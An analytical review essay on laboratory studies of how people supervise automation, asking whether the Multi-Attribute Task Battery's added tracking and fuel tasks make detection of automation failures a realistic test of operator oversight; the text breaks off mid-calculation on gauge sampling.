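# Does an added tracking task make laboratory supervision of automation a realistic test of operator oversight?

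## What the experiments ask people to do, and what "realistic" means

Supervision of automation means watching a system that does a task by itself and stepping in when it fails. Airline pilots do it for much of a flight, and control-room staff do it for whole shifts. Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2017), in *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, describe how automation changed people's role from performing tasks to supervising them. They cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed that a person in this role has two kinds of work left, monitoring and taking over. Supervision is operator oversight when the supervisor is also responsible for the result in a working system, as an airline captain is. A student who watches simulated gauges for course credit is supervising automation without that responsibility.

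In short laboratory sessions, people who have nothing to do but watch the automation catch nearly every failure. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found detection "very efficient" under those conditions, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. This leaves almost no misses for experimenters who want to study why supervisors miss failures. They usually respond by giving participants more to do, most often a tracking task in which they hold a drifting cursor on a target with a joystick. It is not obvious that the misses this produces have much in common with those of a pilot at work.

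### Workload, and two reasons to add a task

The argument for adding a tracking task starts from the premise that a person can process only so much at once. Mental workload is the share of that capacity that current tasks take up. Other definitions differ. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (Schrank, Walocha and colleagues, 2023) defines workload as the gap a person experiences between the processing capability a task requires and the capability they supply. *Operator Strategies Under Varying Conditions of Workload* (Arnegard, 1991) adopts a definition by the NASA researcher Sandra Hart, for whom pilot workload is the burden on the operator of meeting the demands of the job, including effort and emotional response.

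The difference matters when researchers measure workload with a questionnaire. On the standard one, the NASA-TLX, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, and the overall score is a weighted average of these ratings. That score is closer to Hart's cost than to a share of capacity. It can rise because a participant feels more frustrated, even if they look at the gauges just as often.

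A secondary task is one that a person does alongside the task under study. Experimenters use it for two purposes that are easy to confuse. A *probe task* measures spare capacity. For example, a participant flies a simulated approach and presses a key whenever a tone sounds, and slow key presses suggest that the approach leaves little spare capacity. This works only if the participant gives the flying priority and responds to the tones with whatever capacity is left. A *loading task* adds demand. Participants must keep up the added task, because otherwise there is no load, and the experimenter looks for worse performance on the main task.

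Schrank and colleagues used a loading task in their study of remote assistance for automated vehicles. Their participants resolved traffic situations while doing an n-back task, in which they judged whether the current item matched the one *n* items earlier. This task stood in for other work that a remote operator might have, such as a request from another vehicle. Schrank and colleagues also distinguish secondary tasks that serve the main job from those that belong to the operator's other duties and from distractions. Their example of a distraction is a German train controller who was playing a game on his phone before two trains collided at Bad Aibling. Experiments on supervision present the tracking task as one of the operator's other duties, but use it to add workload.

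### The Multi-Attribute Task Battery

Much of this research uses one piece of software, the Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB), developed at NASA's Langley Research Center around 1990. *The multi-attribute task battery for human operator workload and strategic behavior research* (Comstock and Arnegard, 1992) describes it as a set of tasks analogous to what aircrew do in flight, which gives experimenters a high degree of control and lets them test people who are not pilots.

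A participant sits at a desktop computer, wears headphones and sees a screen divided into windows.

- **Gauges.** At the upper left are four vertical scales with moving pointers, which in the version most relevant here stand for the temperature and pressure of two engines. The pointers never sit still. Normally each one wobbles around the middle of its scale, within one unit either way. In a malfunction the wobble continues, but around a point above or below the middle, and the participant presses the key for that gauge. Above the scales are two lights, one normally on and the other normally off, and a change in either also calls for a key press.
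- **Tracking.** Next to the gauges is a window in which a target symbol drifts about. The participant has to keep it inside a small dashed rectangle at the centre.
- **Fuel.** Below is a diagram of six tanks and eight pumps. Two main tanks should each hold 2,500 gallons, and each loses 800 gallons a minute.
- **Radio.** Recorded messages ask for a change of frequency. The participant obeys those that begin with the right call sign, NGT504 in the early versions, and ignores the rest.

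Participants have to keep returning to the fuel task because no pump setting works for long. Each main tank loses 800 gallons a minute. Its fast pump replaces exactly that amount but draws on a small reserve tank, and a reserve of 1,000 gallons lasts 75 seconds at that rate unless the participant refills it. The slower pump draws on an unlimited supply but moves only 600 gallons a minute, so the main tank still loses 200 gallons a minute.

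The pace was brisk in Arnegard's full sessions, where four gauge malfunctions and four light changes occurred every four minutes. That is two events a minute, not counting fuel or radio work.

Arnegard also checked that adding tasks adds workload. Sixteen graduate students did four combinations of tasks in a 64-minute session: gauges and fuel alone, the same with radio, the same with tracking, and all four tasks together. They filled in the NASA-TLX every four minutes. They reported more workload when they did more tasks at once, and the average ratings of the four combinations all differed reliably from one another (F(3,189) = 103.62). The 189 degrees of freedom imply 64 independent raters rather than 16, so the analysis seems to have counted each student's repeated ratings as separate people, which overstates the certainty. An effect that large would very likely survive the correction.

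The battery is still in use. *The Multi-Attribute Task Battery II (MATB-II) Software for Human Performance* (Santiago-Espada, Myer and colleagues, 2011) documents NASA's rewritten version. Its tasks can run either automatically or by hand, according to NASA's catalogue entry, *Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB-II)*. Davis, Bowers and colleagues (2014), in *An Updated Version of the U.S. Air Force Multi-Attribute Task Battery (AF-MATB)*, added task modes that copy published automation experiments. A US Army version described by Vogl et al. (2024) keeps the four classic tasks.

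### Supervising the gauges

In the original battery, the computer could take over only the tracking. Parasuraman, Bahri and Molloy (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, rewrote the software so that it could also run the gauges and the fuel system, and the gauge automation could fail on a schedule. These changes made the battery suitable for studying supervision.

When a gauge malfunctions under automatic control, its pointer shifts away from the middle. A red light comes on to show that the automation has found the malfunction, and after 4 seconds the pointer returns to normal. The correction is delayed so that the participant has something to see, but the participant does nothing. An automation failure also begins with a shifted pointer, but no light comes on and no correction follows at 4 seconds. The pointer keeps wobbling around the wrong place for 10 seconds in all,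 and the participant has to notice it and press the key within that time. The automation's reliability is the percentage of malfunctions that it handles correctly.

A failure in this arrangement triggers no alert, which affects every result that comes from it. The sign of a failure is a displaced pointer without a red light, so participants who rely on the light will miss it unless they also look at the pointers.

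The detection rate also depends on the timer, which limits how long each failure lasts. Suppose a participant glances at the gauges once every 20 seconds and instantly recognises any pointer that is out of place. With MATB-II's default 10-second window, half the failures will begin and end between glances, so the participant will detect only 50% of them. With the 20-second window that Arnegard used for gauge malfunctions, the same participant would catch them all. A miss also has very little consequence, because the pointer returns to the middle by itself and the session continues.

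Experimenters use the gauge task to study automation complacency, which they can measure as poorer detection of malfunctions when automation handles a task than when the person does it by hand. This requires a manual comparison. A low detection rate under automation doesn't show complacency if people who watch the same gauges by hand, with the same tracking to do, miss just as many malfunctions. Other writers use the word for a state of mind. Somon and colleagues mean over-reliance on highly reliable systems. Arnegard, following an earlier author, uses "automatic complacency" for the underload that automation brings, a condition close to boredom. Underload is a poor fit for experiments that produce misses by making people busier. Some of the argument over whether the laboratory captures "complacency" comes from these different meanings.

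### The tracking task and its score

Tracking in the 1992 version uses *first-order*, or velocity, control. Unlike a mouse, which sets the cursor's position, the stick sets how fast the circle moves. If a given push moves the circle at 40 pixels a second and the circle is 80 pixels right of centre, the participant pushes left for two seconds and then lets the stick return. Holding the push any longer moves the circle past the centre.

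The software keeps moving the circle with a *forcing function*, here a sum of sine waves whose frequencies are not multiples of one another, so that the motion has no simple rhythm to learn. The highest frequency in the sum determines how hard the task is. Parasuraman and colleagues tried three values on twelve volunteers and chose the middle one, 0.064 hertz, at which the fastest wave takes about 16 seconds to complete a cycle. The circle then drifts slowly, reaching the edge of the window if the participant leaves it alone. The researchers chose this value because it left room for later experiments to make the task easier or harder, and did not base the choice on how much attention it takes to fly an aeroplane.

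The usual score is root mean square (RMS) error. For *N* samples of the circle's horizontal distance *x* and vertical distance *y* from the centre,

$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[x_i^2 + (K y_i)^2\right]}$$

where *K* converts vertical pixels into horizontal ones. Squaring gives large deviations extra weight. Take a participant who stays 20 pixels off centre for 15 seconds: the RMS error is 20. Another participant keeps the circle dead centre for 12 seconds, looks away, and has it 100 pixels off for the remaining 3. The average distance is again 20 pixels, but the RMS error over the 15 seconds is √(10,000 × 3/15), or about 45.

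So the score can penalize looking away, by an amount that depends on the scoring interval. Arnegard computed RMS error over 15-second intervals, which is also the default in MATB-II. The 1992 procedure computed it for each second and then averaged the results, which gives both participants in the example a score of 20. Two laboratories can therefore run what looks like the same tracking task but penalize a glance at the gauges differently. Participants may not respond to the penalty, because they see the circle but may never see the score.

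### What the designers were after

Parasuraman's group worked for a US Navy programme on adaptive automation, in which a system shifts tasks between pilot and computer as demands change. They listed six criteria for their tasks. The tasks had to resemble something crews do in flight and have counterparts in experimental psychology. The software had to run on a cheap personal computer and deliver performance data continuously. Both pilots and non-pilots had to be able to do the tasks. Finally, where likeness to real aircraft operations conflicted with control over the experiment, the group would strike a balance "with a bias towards experimental control", at least in the early stages.

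The battery's designers acknowledged that its displays had the feel of a cockpit or a power plant control room but were not exact copies of any real system. Their criteria were sensible for obtaining baseline measurements for later experiments. But the criteria did not require participants to divide their attention among the tasks the way crews do, so the battery should not get credit for reproducing that aspect of crews' work.

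The word "secondary" can also mislead. In the design of a supervision experiment, the automated gauges are the task of interest and tracking is the addition, but participants may not see it that way. In their 1992 experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues told eight students to give the tasks equal priority, but the students appeared to protect their tracking performance when the load was highest. They suggested that the students may have seen tracking as more important. That is a guess about eight people who were monitoring the gauges manually, not supervising automation. It is plausible, though, because the circle moves all the time and tracking visibly gets worse when neglected, while the gauges usually require no action.

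If the same happens under automation, the loading task has become the main job and participants fit supervision in around it. An experimenter may want this, since a pilot who is hand-flying also has reason to put flying first. But the result then concerns people whose main job is something other than supervision, and applying it to someone whose whole job is to watch requires further argument.

### Three things "realistic" can mean

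People who call an experiment realistic or unrealistic may be talking about its fidelity, its ecological validity, or the generality of a causal effect.

*Fidelity* is how closely a simulation's equipment, tasks and events copy the real ones. An engineer can judge it without testing any participants. The MATB has low fidelity, according to its designers.

*Ecological validity* is how far behaviour in a study represents behaviour in the setting the study is about. Establishing it requires knowing how people behave in that setting. Lewis and Gutzwiller (2023), in *Examining post-error performance in a complex multitasking environment*, call an experiment with the MATB "ecologically valid". They justify the phrase by contrasting the MATB with standard laboratory tasks such as the Stroop task, where a person names the ink colour of a printed colour word. Pilots and surgical teams juggle several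 jobs at once, and the Stroop task involves only one. The comparison is fair, but it supports a claim about fidelity, that the MATB has a feature in common with the work. The participants were engineering students at Arizona State University, and the comparison does not show whether they neglect the same things as an airline captain.

The *generality of a causal effect* is whether a cause that operates in the experiment also operates elsewhere. For example, a manual task that requires visual attention could make students, pilots and train drivers all check automated gauges less often, even if the size of the effect differed tenfold between them. A crude simulation can reveal such a cause. Even an exact replica of a cockpit can produce unrepresentative behaviour if the crew know that something will go wrong within the hour.

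No pilot's job looks like the MATB, as critics often point out, but that doesn't settle what causes operators to miss failures. Replication, the usual defence of these experiments, supports their causal finding without establishing how often crews miss failures. Ten laboratories using the same joystick and the same 10-second timer could all get the same wrong rate.

In a realistic test of operator oversight, the competing work would have to be as easy to postpone as it is on the job and come at the same times. A pilot can usually postpone paperwork, but a participant who lets go of the joystick loses the circle within seconds. Arnegard points out that automation does most of the flying between take-off and landing and leaves the crew with too little to do, so continuous manual tracking alongside automated systems imitates the busy phases of a flight better than the long quiet ones.

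In a realistic test, failures would be about as rare, and as easy or hard to see, as they are at work. Participants who see an engine gauge go out of range every minute learn to expect trouble, whereas a crew may fly for months without any. Participants would also need an operator's knowledge of the system, including the trust or distrust that comes from long use. They would have to deal with a failure after detecting it. In the MATB they do this with a single key press, so the experiment covers monitoring, one of Bainbridge's two kinds of work, but leaves out almost everything that makes the other, taking over, difficult. Finally, participants would have to be responsible for the outcome, which is the hardest condition to arrange with volunteers.

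Some claims require only part of this list. Ratings from students are enough to show that tracking raises workload, at least for students. To show that laboratory misses and operational misses have the same causes, the competing work has to draw attention away in the same way in both settings, and people have to be able to detect the failures by the same kind of looking. Estimating how often real operators miss failures requires the whole list. The competing work is the easiest item to manipulate, because an experimenter can switch the tracking window on for some participants and off for others.

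## Experiments comparing supervision alone with supervision plus manual tasks

In one of the first experiments on automation complacency, participants had no tracking task and showed almost no complacency. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, studied a kind of computer aid that the US Federal Aviation Administration was then planning, which would warn controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. They expected people with the aid to search the display less and so miss conflicts that the aid failed to report.

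Forty students with no air traffic training each spent two hours at a console that resembled a controller's radar unit, with all their tasks on one display. Sixteen aircraft moved along two diagonal flight paths, each with a label showing its altitude and speed. Sometimes three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude, which was easy to spot. At other times two aircraft on the same path had the same altitude, which participants could detect only by comparing labels. They then had to judge whether the two aircraft would meet and, if so, give one of them a new altitude. Participants had 90 seconds to detect each event, and events came 200 seconds apart on average.

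Half the students had the aid, which showed a message when it found two aircraft at the same altitude. In each student's session, it reported 22 of the 24 same-altitude events, a reliability of about 92%. It missed two conflicts, one about 15 minutes into the session and one in the last 10 to 15 minutes. The other half saw the same traffic without an aid, so Thackray and Touchstone could compare the two groups on the conflicts the aid missed.

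Students with the aid detected 35 of these 40 conflicts, and students without it detected 36 of 40. Every student caught the early conflict, but five with the aid and four without it missed the late one, which came in the last half hour. With only 20 students in each group, a rough 95% confidence interval for the aid's effect on detecting the late conflict runs from a loss of about 30 percentage points to a gain of about 20. Thackray and Touchstone found no lasting loss of detection, but their experiment was too small to rule out a substantial one.

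The aid slowed students down at first. Students with the aid took an average of 28.2 seconds to notice the early conflict, compared with 14.1 seconds for students without it. For the late conflict, the averages were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap narrowed mainly because the students without the aid got slower.

These delays did not count as misses because participants had 90 seconds to respond. Under the 10-second limit of the MATB's gauge task, a delay of 28 seconds would have been a miss. The displays are too different for a direct conversion, but the time limit may explain some of the difference between this experiment's results and later ones.

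Thackray and Touchstone suggested that motivation explained the result. They had told students with the aid that backing it up was an important part of their task, and in their experience students took such tasks seriously and often seemed to see themselves as real controllers. The students still became more bored and tired over the session. On a nine-point scale, their boredom rose from about 3 to 6 and their tiredness from about 5 to 7, with no reliable difference between the groups. The researchers also warned that two hours was a short time and that future aids would probably fail far less often.

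### Adding tracking and fuel management

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tried to produce the loss that Thackray and Touchstone had failed to find. According to the NASA researcher Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, Parasuraman's team thought the earlier participants had escaped complacency because the session was fairly short and monitoring was their only task. The team's own results count against the first reason, because their four 30-minute sessions added up to the same two hours as the earlier study, and the loss appeared after about 20 minutes. The number of tasks is therefore the likelier explanation, though the two studies differed in other ways.

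The 1993 paper contains two experiments with 40 participants in all. A 1992 US Navy report by Parasuraman and colleagues describes in detail what appears to be the first experiment. It had 24 adults, which would leave 16 for the second. They did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand throughout, while the computer handled the gauges and sometimes failed. Each 10-minute block contained 16 gauge malfunctions.

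Some participants supervised automation with *constant reliability*. For half of them the computer handled 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block (87.5%), and for the other half it handled 9 (56.25%). Other participants supervised automation with *variable reliability*, which switched between these two levels every 10 minutes. In the last 20 minutes of the fourth session, the computer stopped handling malfunctions for everyone, to simulate a complete breakdown.

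The comparison came from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of *premature cognitive commitment*. She proposed that people form an attitude to a device when they first encounter it, and that this attitude hardens if the device keeps appearing in the same way. Parasuraman and colleagues reasoned that automation with a steady failure rate would produce this commitment, while automation with a changing rate would not, even if both failed equally often on average.

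Participants detected 33% of automation failures when the automation's reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. The two groups differed reliably in all twelve 10-minute blocks except the first. When the computer stopped handling malfunctions altogether, participants who had supervised automation with constant reliability began to catch more of them, but never as many as the other group.

In the second experiment, participants' only task was to supervise the gauges. They detected nearly 100% of failures, whether reliability was constant or variable. Together, the experiments suggest that constant reliability harms supervision mainly or only when people also have manual tasks.

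The variable-reliability group used the same joystick, managed the same tanks and had the same 10 seconds to respond as the constant-reliability group, yet still caught four failures in five. The two groups' tracking and fuel scores did not differ reliably, so the variable-reliability group did not achieve this by neglecting the manual work. Tracking and fuel management are therefore not enough, by themselves, to make people miss most failures.

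These percentages imply a large difference in behaviour. If participants glanced at the gauges at regular intervals and recognised every displaced pointer, a detection rate of 33% would correspond to a glance every 30 seconds, and 82% to a glance every 12 seconds. Real glances are less regular, and people can look at a pointer without noticing that it is out of place. Researchers have examined this possibility by recording eye movements.

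Parasuraman and colleagues were surprised to find that, among participants with constant automation, the level of reliability made no statistically significant difference. People whose computer failed seven times every 10 minutes supervised it about as badly as people whose computer failed twice. If misses came from trust that builds up as automation succeeds, people supervising the less reliable computer should have stayed more alert. The subgroups were small, perhaps six people each, so a real difference could have gone undetected. Participants may also not have realized how often the computer failed, because failures on the gauge task triggered no alert and someone who seldom looked at the gauges had little chance to notice them.

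The instructions complicate the comparison with Thackray and Touchstone, who stressed the supervising role in theirs. In the Navy report's experiment, participants had to give all three tasks equal attention during practice. Before the main sessions, the experimenters told them that the computer would now handle the gauges and that they should focus on tracking and fuel. They added that the automation was not completely reliable and that participants had to supervise it and respond to whatever it missed. Participants who neglected the gauges were therefore partly following instructions.

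People given the manual tasks had more to do and were also told that something else mattered more than the gauges. People with only the gauges to watch had no other task to put first, so comparing the two experiments doesn't separate the effect of the extra work from the effect of that instruction.

### How much of the loss comes from load

A third detection rate helps separate the effect of the manual tasks from that of the automation. When participants monitored the gauges without automation, while also tracking and managing fuel, they detected somewhat over 70% of malfunctions.

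| Who handles the gauges | Gauges only | Gauges with tracking and fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Participant, by hand | no figure | somewhat over 70% |
| Automation of constant reliability | nearly 100% | 33% |
| Automation of variable reliability | nearly 100% | 82% |

People who have only the gauges to watch detect nearly every problem. When manual tasks are added and people watch the gauges by hand, detection falls by just under 30 percentage points, to a little over 70%. When constant-reliability automation takes over the gauges, detection falls by about another 40 points, to 33%. Only the second drop meets the definition of complacency, because the manual tasks stay the same while the gauges change from manual to automated.

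The split is only approximate because the figure of nearly 100% comes from a separate condition, in which different people were supervising automation. Using it as the baseline assumes that people watching only the gauges by hand would do equally well, which is plausible. The manual figure appears to come from a short practice period before the main sessions. If people improve at watching gauges by hand, then by the end of the experiment load reduced detection by less than 30 points, and automation reduced it by more than estimated. The 82% under variable reliability suggests some improvement, since those participants caught more failures with automation than people had caught by hand during practice.

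The share of the loss attributed to load also depends on whether load or automation is added first. Detection starts at nearly 100%, and people who supervise constant automation with nothing else to do still catch nearly everything. Adding the manual tasks then lowers detection to 33%, a drop of over 65 points. Load thus accounts for practically all of the loss when it is added second, compared with less than half when it is added first.

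Both calculations are correct, but the misses cannot be divided between manual work and constant automation because the two did much more harm together than separately. A critic who blames the manual tasks and a defender who blames the automation can therefore cite the same table.

The automation was also still useful when people supervised it poorly. At 87.5% reliability, the computer handled 14 of every 16 malfunctions, and a participant who caught a third of the rest brought the total to about 92%, well above the roughly 70% that people managed by hand. At 56.25% reliability, the same calculation gives about 71%, which is about the same as working by hand. Parasuraman and colleagues found that person and computer together did better under variable reliability, particularly once the automation had stopped working altogether. At that point the participant had to find every malfunction, and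 slow or infrequent checking did the most harm.

### One failure per session

Even the more reliable automation in these experiments missed one gauge malfunction in eight, and participants supervising it encountered a failure every five minutes on average. An airline would not accept an engine monitor that unreliable, so the results may not apply to equipment that people have good reason to trust. The experiments could overstate how well people supervise reliable equipment if frequent failures keep participants watchful, or understate it if those failures lead participants to treat the gauges as a nuisance and concentrate on the joystick.

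In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) made the automation fail only once per session. They divided 36 students into three groups. One group supervised the gauges while doing the manual tasks, another supervised only the gauges, and the third did only a simple visual monitoring task. The detection rate was 58% with the manual tasks, 88% with the gauges alone and 42% in the simple visual task.

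These percentages are based on few observations. Twelve people with one result each could not produce 88%, because ten out of twelve is 83% and eleven is 92%. The three figures do fit 14, 21 and 10 detections out of 24, which would be the total if each of the twelve people completed two sessions. If so, there were seven fewer detections with the manual tasks. The effect is in the same direction as in the 1993 results, but a few different responses would have changed its size considerably.

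The single-failure experiment answers part of the objection, since manual tasks impaired supervision even when the computer didn't fail every few minutes. But one failure per session is still far more than a crew would see, and participants can guess that one is coming. The higher detection rate (58%, compared with 33% in 1993) also doesn't show that people supervise better when failures are rarer. The 1993 figure averages over many failures per person after time with the automation, while the later figure measures how often people caught a single failure.

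The 42% detection rate matters most for the choice of method. Students with a simple display and no other work missed the failure more often than they caught it, and did no better than students with the full manual load. The gauges-only group also had no added task but had a detection rate of 88%, so competing work cannot explain the difference. The displays differed, and perhaps a dull one is harder to keep watching than four moving pointers.

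In Thackray and Touchstone's experiment, students without the aid took an average of 19.8 seconds to find two aircraft at the same altitude in the first hour and 30.4 seconds in the second. They didn't slow down on the easily visible Xs and never missed one. Thackray and Touchstone concluded that long monitoring mainly impairs the detection of events that take some thought to recognize. This fits poorly with the low detection rate in Molloy and Parasuraman's simple task, unless the failure there was hard to see as well as rare. Still, both experiments show that supervision can fail when people have nothing else to do.

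People who only watch the automation catch nearly every failure with certain displays, failure rates and session lengths, but a long or monotonous watch can also make them miss failures. This weakens the usual reason for adding a tracking task, which is to produce misses. A long or monotonous watch may also imitate the quiet middle of a flight better than a tracking task does.

### Replications with manual tasks throughout

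Bailey and Scerbo (2007) studied even rarer failures in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*. Participants performed a simulated flight task by hand while they watched several aircraft displays for failures. The researchers also tested whether people would detect a single automation failure in three sessions. As reliability approached realistic levels, participants trusted the automation more and monitored it much less well. Their monitoring also got worse as they gained experience with the system.

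These results differ from the 1993 finding that the level of reliability made no difference, perhaps because the studies tested different ranges of reliability. Automation that fails seven times in 10 minutes and automation that fails twice are both plainly unreliable, whereas Bailey and Scerbo tested systems that people could reasonably come to trust. The decline with experience also suggests that laboratory misses may not be just beginners' errors, although three sessions are very little experience for an operator.

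Bailey and Scerbo also varied how demanding the monitoring was, and detection was worse on the more demanding displays. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004), a dissertation that seems to describe the same experiments, ranked the complexity of monitoring among the most important influences on detection. Participants did the manual flight task with every display, so these differences must come from the monitoring itself. Two laboratories could therefore use identical tracking tasks and get very different detection rates if one chose gauges that take more thought to read.

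In an experiment that Prinzel summarises, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) again found that participants supervised automation poorly when its reliability was constant at 87.5% and better when it alternated between 56.25% and 87.5%. Moving the gauges to the centre of the screen did not prevent the misses. Prinzel's conclusion that the effect is fairly robust is reasonable, but Prinzel's further claim that it applies to a wide variety of reliability schedules goes beyond this evidence, because the replication reused two of the schedules from the original experiment.

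Singh, Tiwari and Singh tested a larger sample of 120 non-pilots, giving them either 30 or 60 minutes of training with the automation. They too found more complacency when its reliability was high and constant.

Some of the NASA experiments tested which people are most prone to complacency. Gawron (2019) describes one, conducted by Prinzel and three colleagues in 2001, in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, a review for the MITRE Corporation. Forty undergraduates supervised an automated system while manually performing a tracking task and a fuel-management task, in two 40-minute sessions a day apart. They first completed a 20-item questionnaire on their attitudes to everyday automation, including a statement about cash machines saving time compared with bank tellers. The researchers split them at the median score into groups with high and low *complacency potential*.

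Students with high complacency potential monitored the automation less well, as the researchers expected, but they also tracked less well. If they had missed failures because they were attending to the joystick, they should have tracked at least as well as the other students. People who scored high on the complacency questionnaire also tended to score high on proneness to boredom (a correlation of 0.60) and on everyday lapses such as failing to notice signposts (0.71). A general tendency to drift off could therefore explain both the poor monitoring and the poor tracking, with little role for competition between the tasks.

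Prinzel's own 2002 experiment used the same three tasks to study self-efficacy, a person's confidence in being able to do the job. He found that confidence in one's monitoring reduced complacency but also restricted how people managed their workload. Personality and confidence change how well people supervise automation even when everyone has the same manual work, as do reliability and display complexity.

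However, these replications do not test the effect of added load, because all their participants had manual work to do. They can show how reliability, experience or personality affects a busy supervisor, but not how busy supervisors compare with people who only watch. The evidence for that comparison comes largely from the two experiments of 1993 and the single-failure experiment of 1996, all by Parasuraman's group.

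### What tracking contributes by itself

Even those experiments don't isolate tracking, because the researchers added and removed tracking and fuel management together. The two tasks make different demands, since a participant can often delay a pump change for several seconds without harm, but not a correction to the tracking circle. Either task could have produced most of the loss, or the combination could have mattered more than either. People usually describe these studies as experiments with "a tracking task", which attributes any effect of fuel management to tracking.

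A direct test would need four groups supervising the same gauges, one with no other task, one with tracking, one with fuel management, and one with both. All four would need the same instructions about how much the gauges matter.

Another experiment in the 1992 Navy report by Parasuraman and colleagues provides some evidence on the effect of tracking by itself. In 10-minute blocks, 24 young adults did all three tasks by hand, then left one to the computer, then took it back, and they went through this cycle four times. For six of them, the computer took over tracking while they kept monitoring the gauges and managing the fuel by hand. Any change in their gauge monitoring therefore reflects the removal of manual tracking, apart from the effects of practice.

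The six participants monitored the gauges more accurately when the computer did the tracking, but the benefit faded over the four cycles. Accuracy may have reached its ceiling, but response times still had room to improve, and the benefit disappeared there too. So tracking interfered with watching the gauges at first, and a couple of hours' practice removed most of the interference. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the sample was small and the fully manual block always came first in each cycle. It also concerns people who were monitoring the gauges manually.

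The same experiment gives a rough idea of how people supervise automation without a manual tracking task. Participants had to note any odd behaviour by the automation, such as a slow drift of the tracking target, and report it afterwards. Those supervising automatic tracking missed or forgot half of these deviations, although their only manual tasks were the gauges and the fuel. Those supervising automatic gauges while tracking and managing fuel reported 40%, and those supervising automatic fuel management reported 25%. The reports depended on memory and the deviations differed from task to task, so the differences between these percentages mean little.

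In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues ran two experiments in which participants supervised an automated monitoring system and managed resources while a tracking task switched between manual and automatic during the session. In the first experiment, electrical recordings from some participants' scalps controlled the changes. Each of the other participants received the same schedule of changes as someone in that group, but had no control over it.

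This pairing gave both groups the same amount of tracking, so the comparison tests whether it matters what controls the changes. It made no reliable difference to performance. In the second experiment, participants could press a button to hand tracking to the computer for 10 seconds. Those who had the button managed resources less well and reported a higher workload than partners who received the same relief without asking for it. Deciding when to hand over a task evidently adds work, and participants don't make that decision when tracking is either forced on them or left out entirely.

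Performance also changed differently over time in the Navy report's two experiments. When people monitored the gauges manually, practice largely removed the interference from tracking. When they supervised constant-reliability automation while also tracking and managing fuel, the gap between them and the variable-reliability group grew over the two hours. If the manual tasks had simply left too little capacity for the gauges, practice should have helped there too. That the loss persisted suggests people had got into the habit of looking elsewhere, or of looking at the gauges without taking in what they showed.

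## How the tracking task draws attention away from the automation

A participant who misses an automation failure either didn't look at the gauges during the 10 seconds it lasted, or looked and didn't notice that a pointer was out of place. A tracking task could cause the first by keeping people's eyes on the drifting circle, and the second by taking up so much of their processing capacity that they don't take in what they see. The difference affects how far the results apply to operator oversight, because much of the competing work in a cockpit or control room is talking, which doesn't occupy the eyes. If tracking causes misses only by keeping people's eyes off the gauges, it is a poor substitute for a conversation with air traffic control.

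### Three explanations, and what a spoken task would do

In 1973 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described attention as a single limited pool that every demanding task draws on. A person who is busy tracking therefore has less attention left for the gauges.

The engineering psychologist Christopher Wickens replaced the single pool of attention with several. In his multiple-resource model, seeing and hearing draw on different resources, as do processing spatial and verbal material, and thinking and acting. Two tasks interfere most when they need the same resources. Tracking and watching gauges both involve judging positions by eye, so they should interfere a good deal.

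People can look directly at only one place at a time, so while they look at the circle they can't read a pointer elsewhere on the screen. Explaining this conflict doesn't require a theory of mental capacity. Parasuraman and colleagues call it structural interference, a term that also covers two tasks needing the same hand.

These explanations lead to different predictions if participants answer spoken questions aloud instead of tracking, or if the experimenter lays the gauges over the tracking display.

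| Cause of the misses | Spoken task, as demanding as the tracking | Gauges laid over the tracking display |
|---|---|---|
| One pool of capacity | As many misses as with tracking | As many misses as before |
| Separate resources | Fewer misses, though answering still takes thought | Most misses remain, because both tasks are still visual and spatial |
| Competition for the eyes | Almost no misses | Almost no misses |

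The spoken-task prediction is hard to test fairly. The experimenter has to show that the questions are as demanding as the tracking without using missed gauge failures to measure demand, which would make the argument circular. The review *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance* (2020) repeats an old complaint that "resources" is too general a metaphor to explain much.

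Phillips and Madhavan used the kind of design such a test needs. Their participants searched for targets in a simulated airport luggage-screening task, with an automated aid that was 70% reliable. The distracting second task was either visual or auditory, with either spatial or verbal content. The participants also searched the images themselves, so they did more than supervise the aid. Testing the same four kinds of distraction alongside the MATB's automated gauges would show more directly whether tracking impairs monitoring by competing for visual attention.

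The 2020 review also proposes that attention lapses because the brain suppresses competing information to protect its current goal, rather than because its capacity is limited. On this account, a participant absorbed in tracking ignores the gauges despite having capacity to spare. If limited capacity were the cause, people with a larger working memory should be better at noticing unexpected events while they are busy, but several studies found no such correlation. People's minds also wander during passive monitoring, even though it is undemanding. The evidence on unexpected events applies only partly to the gauge experiments, because their participants know that failures will occur.

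In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton propose that attentional capacity shrinks when a person has too little to do, a theory they call malleable attentional resources. If they are right, adding a tracking task to a very dull monitoring task could improve detection. Molloy and Parasuraman's single-failure experiment showed no such benefit for the gauges, which people supervised better without manual tasks. The theory fits the simple visual display in the same experiment better, because participants there had nothing else to do and detected only 42% of failures. An experimenter could test the theory by adding tracking to that display.

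### How often a person has to look

We can estimate how often a person must look at a tracking task by using the sampling theorem. According to this theorem, a signal with no frequency above *W* cycles a second can be reconstructed from regular samples taken 2*W* times a second. In the 1960s the American researcher John Senders applied this idea to people watching instruments. By this estimate, a circle whose movement has a cut-off of 0.06 hertz needs 0.12 looks a second, or about one every 8 seconds.

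The same calculation for the three tracking difficulties that Parasuraman's group tried in 1992 gives one look every 31 seconds at 0.016 hertz, every 7.8 seconds at 0.064 hertz and every 4.5 seconds at 0.112 hertz. These figures are illustrations, not measurements. Participants probably look at the circle more often than the theorem requires, because the theorem concerns only following a signal, whereas they also have to correct the circle's position and usually watch it while they do so.

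For the gauges, if a failure lasts 10 seconds and the participant looks every *T* seconds, with *T* at least 10, the chance that a look falls within the failure is

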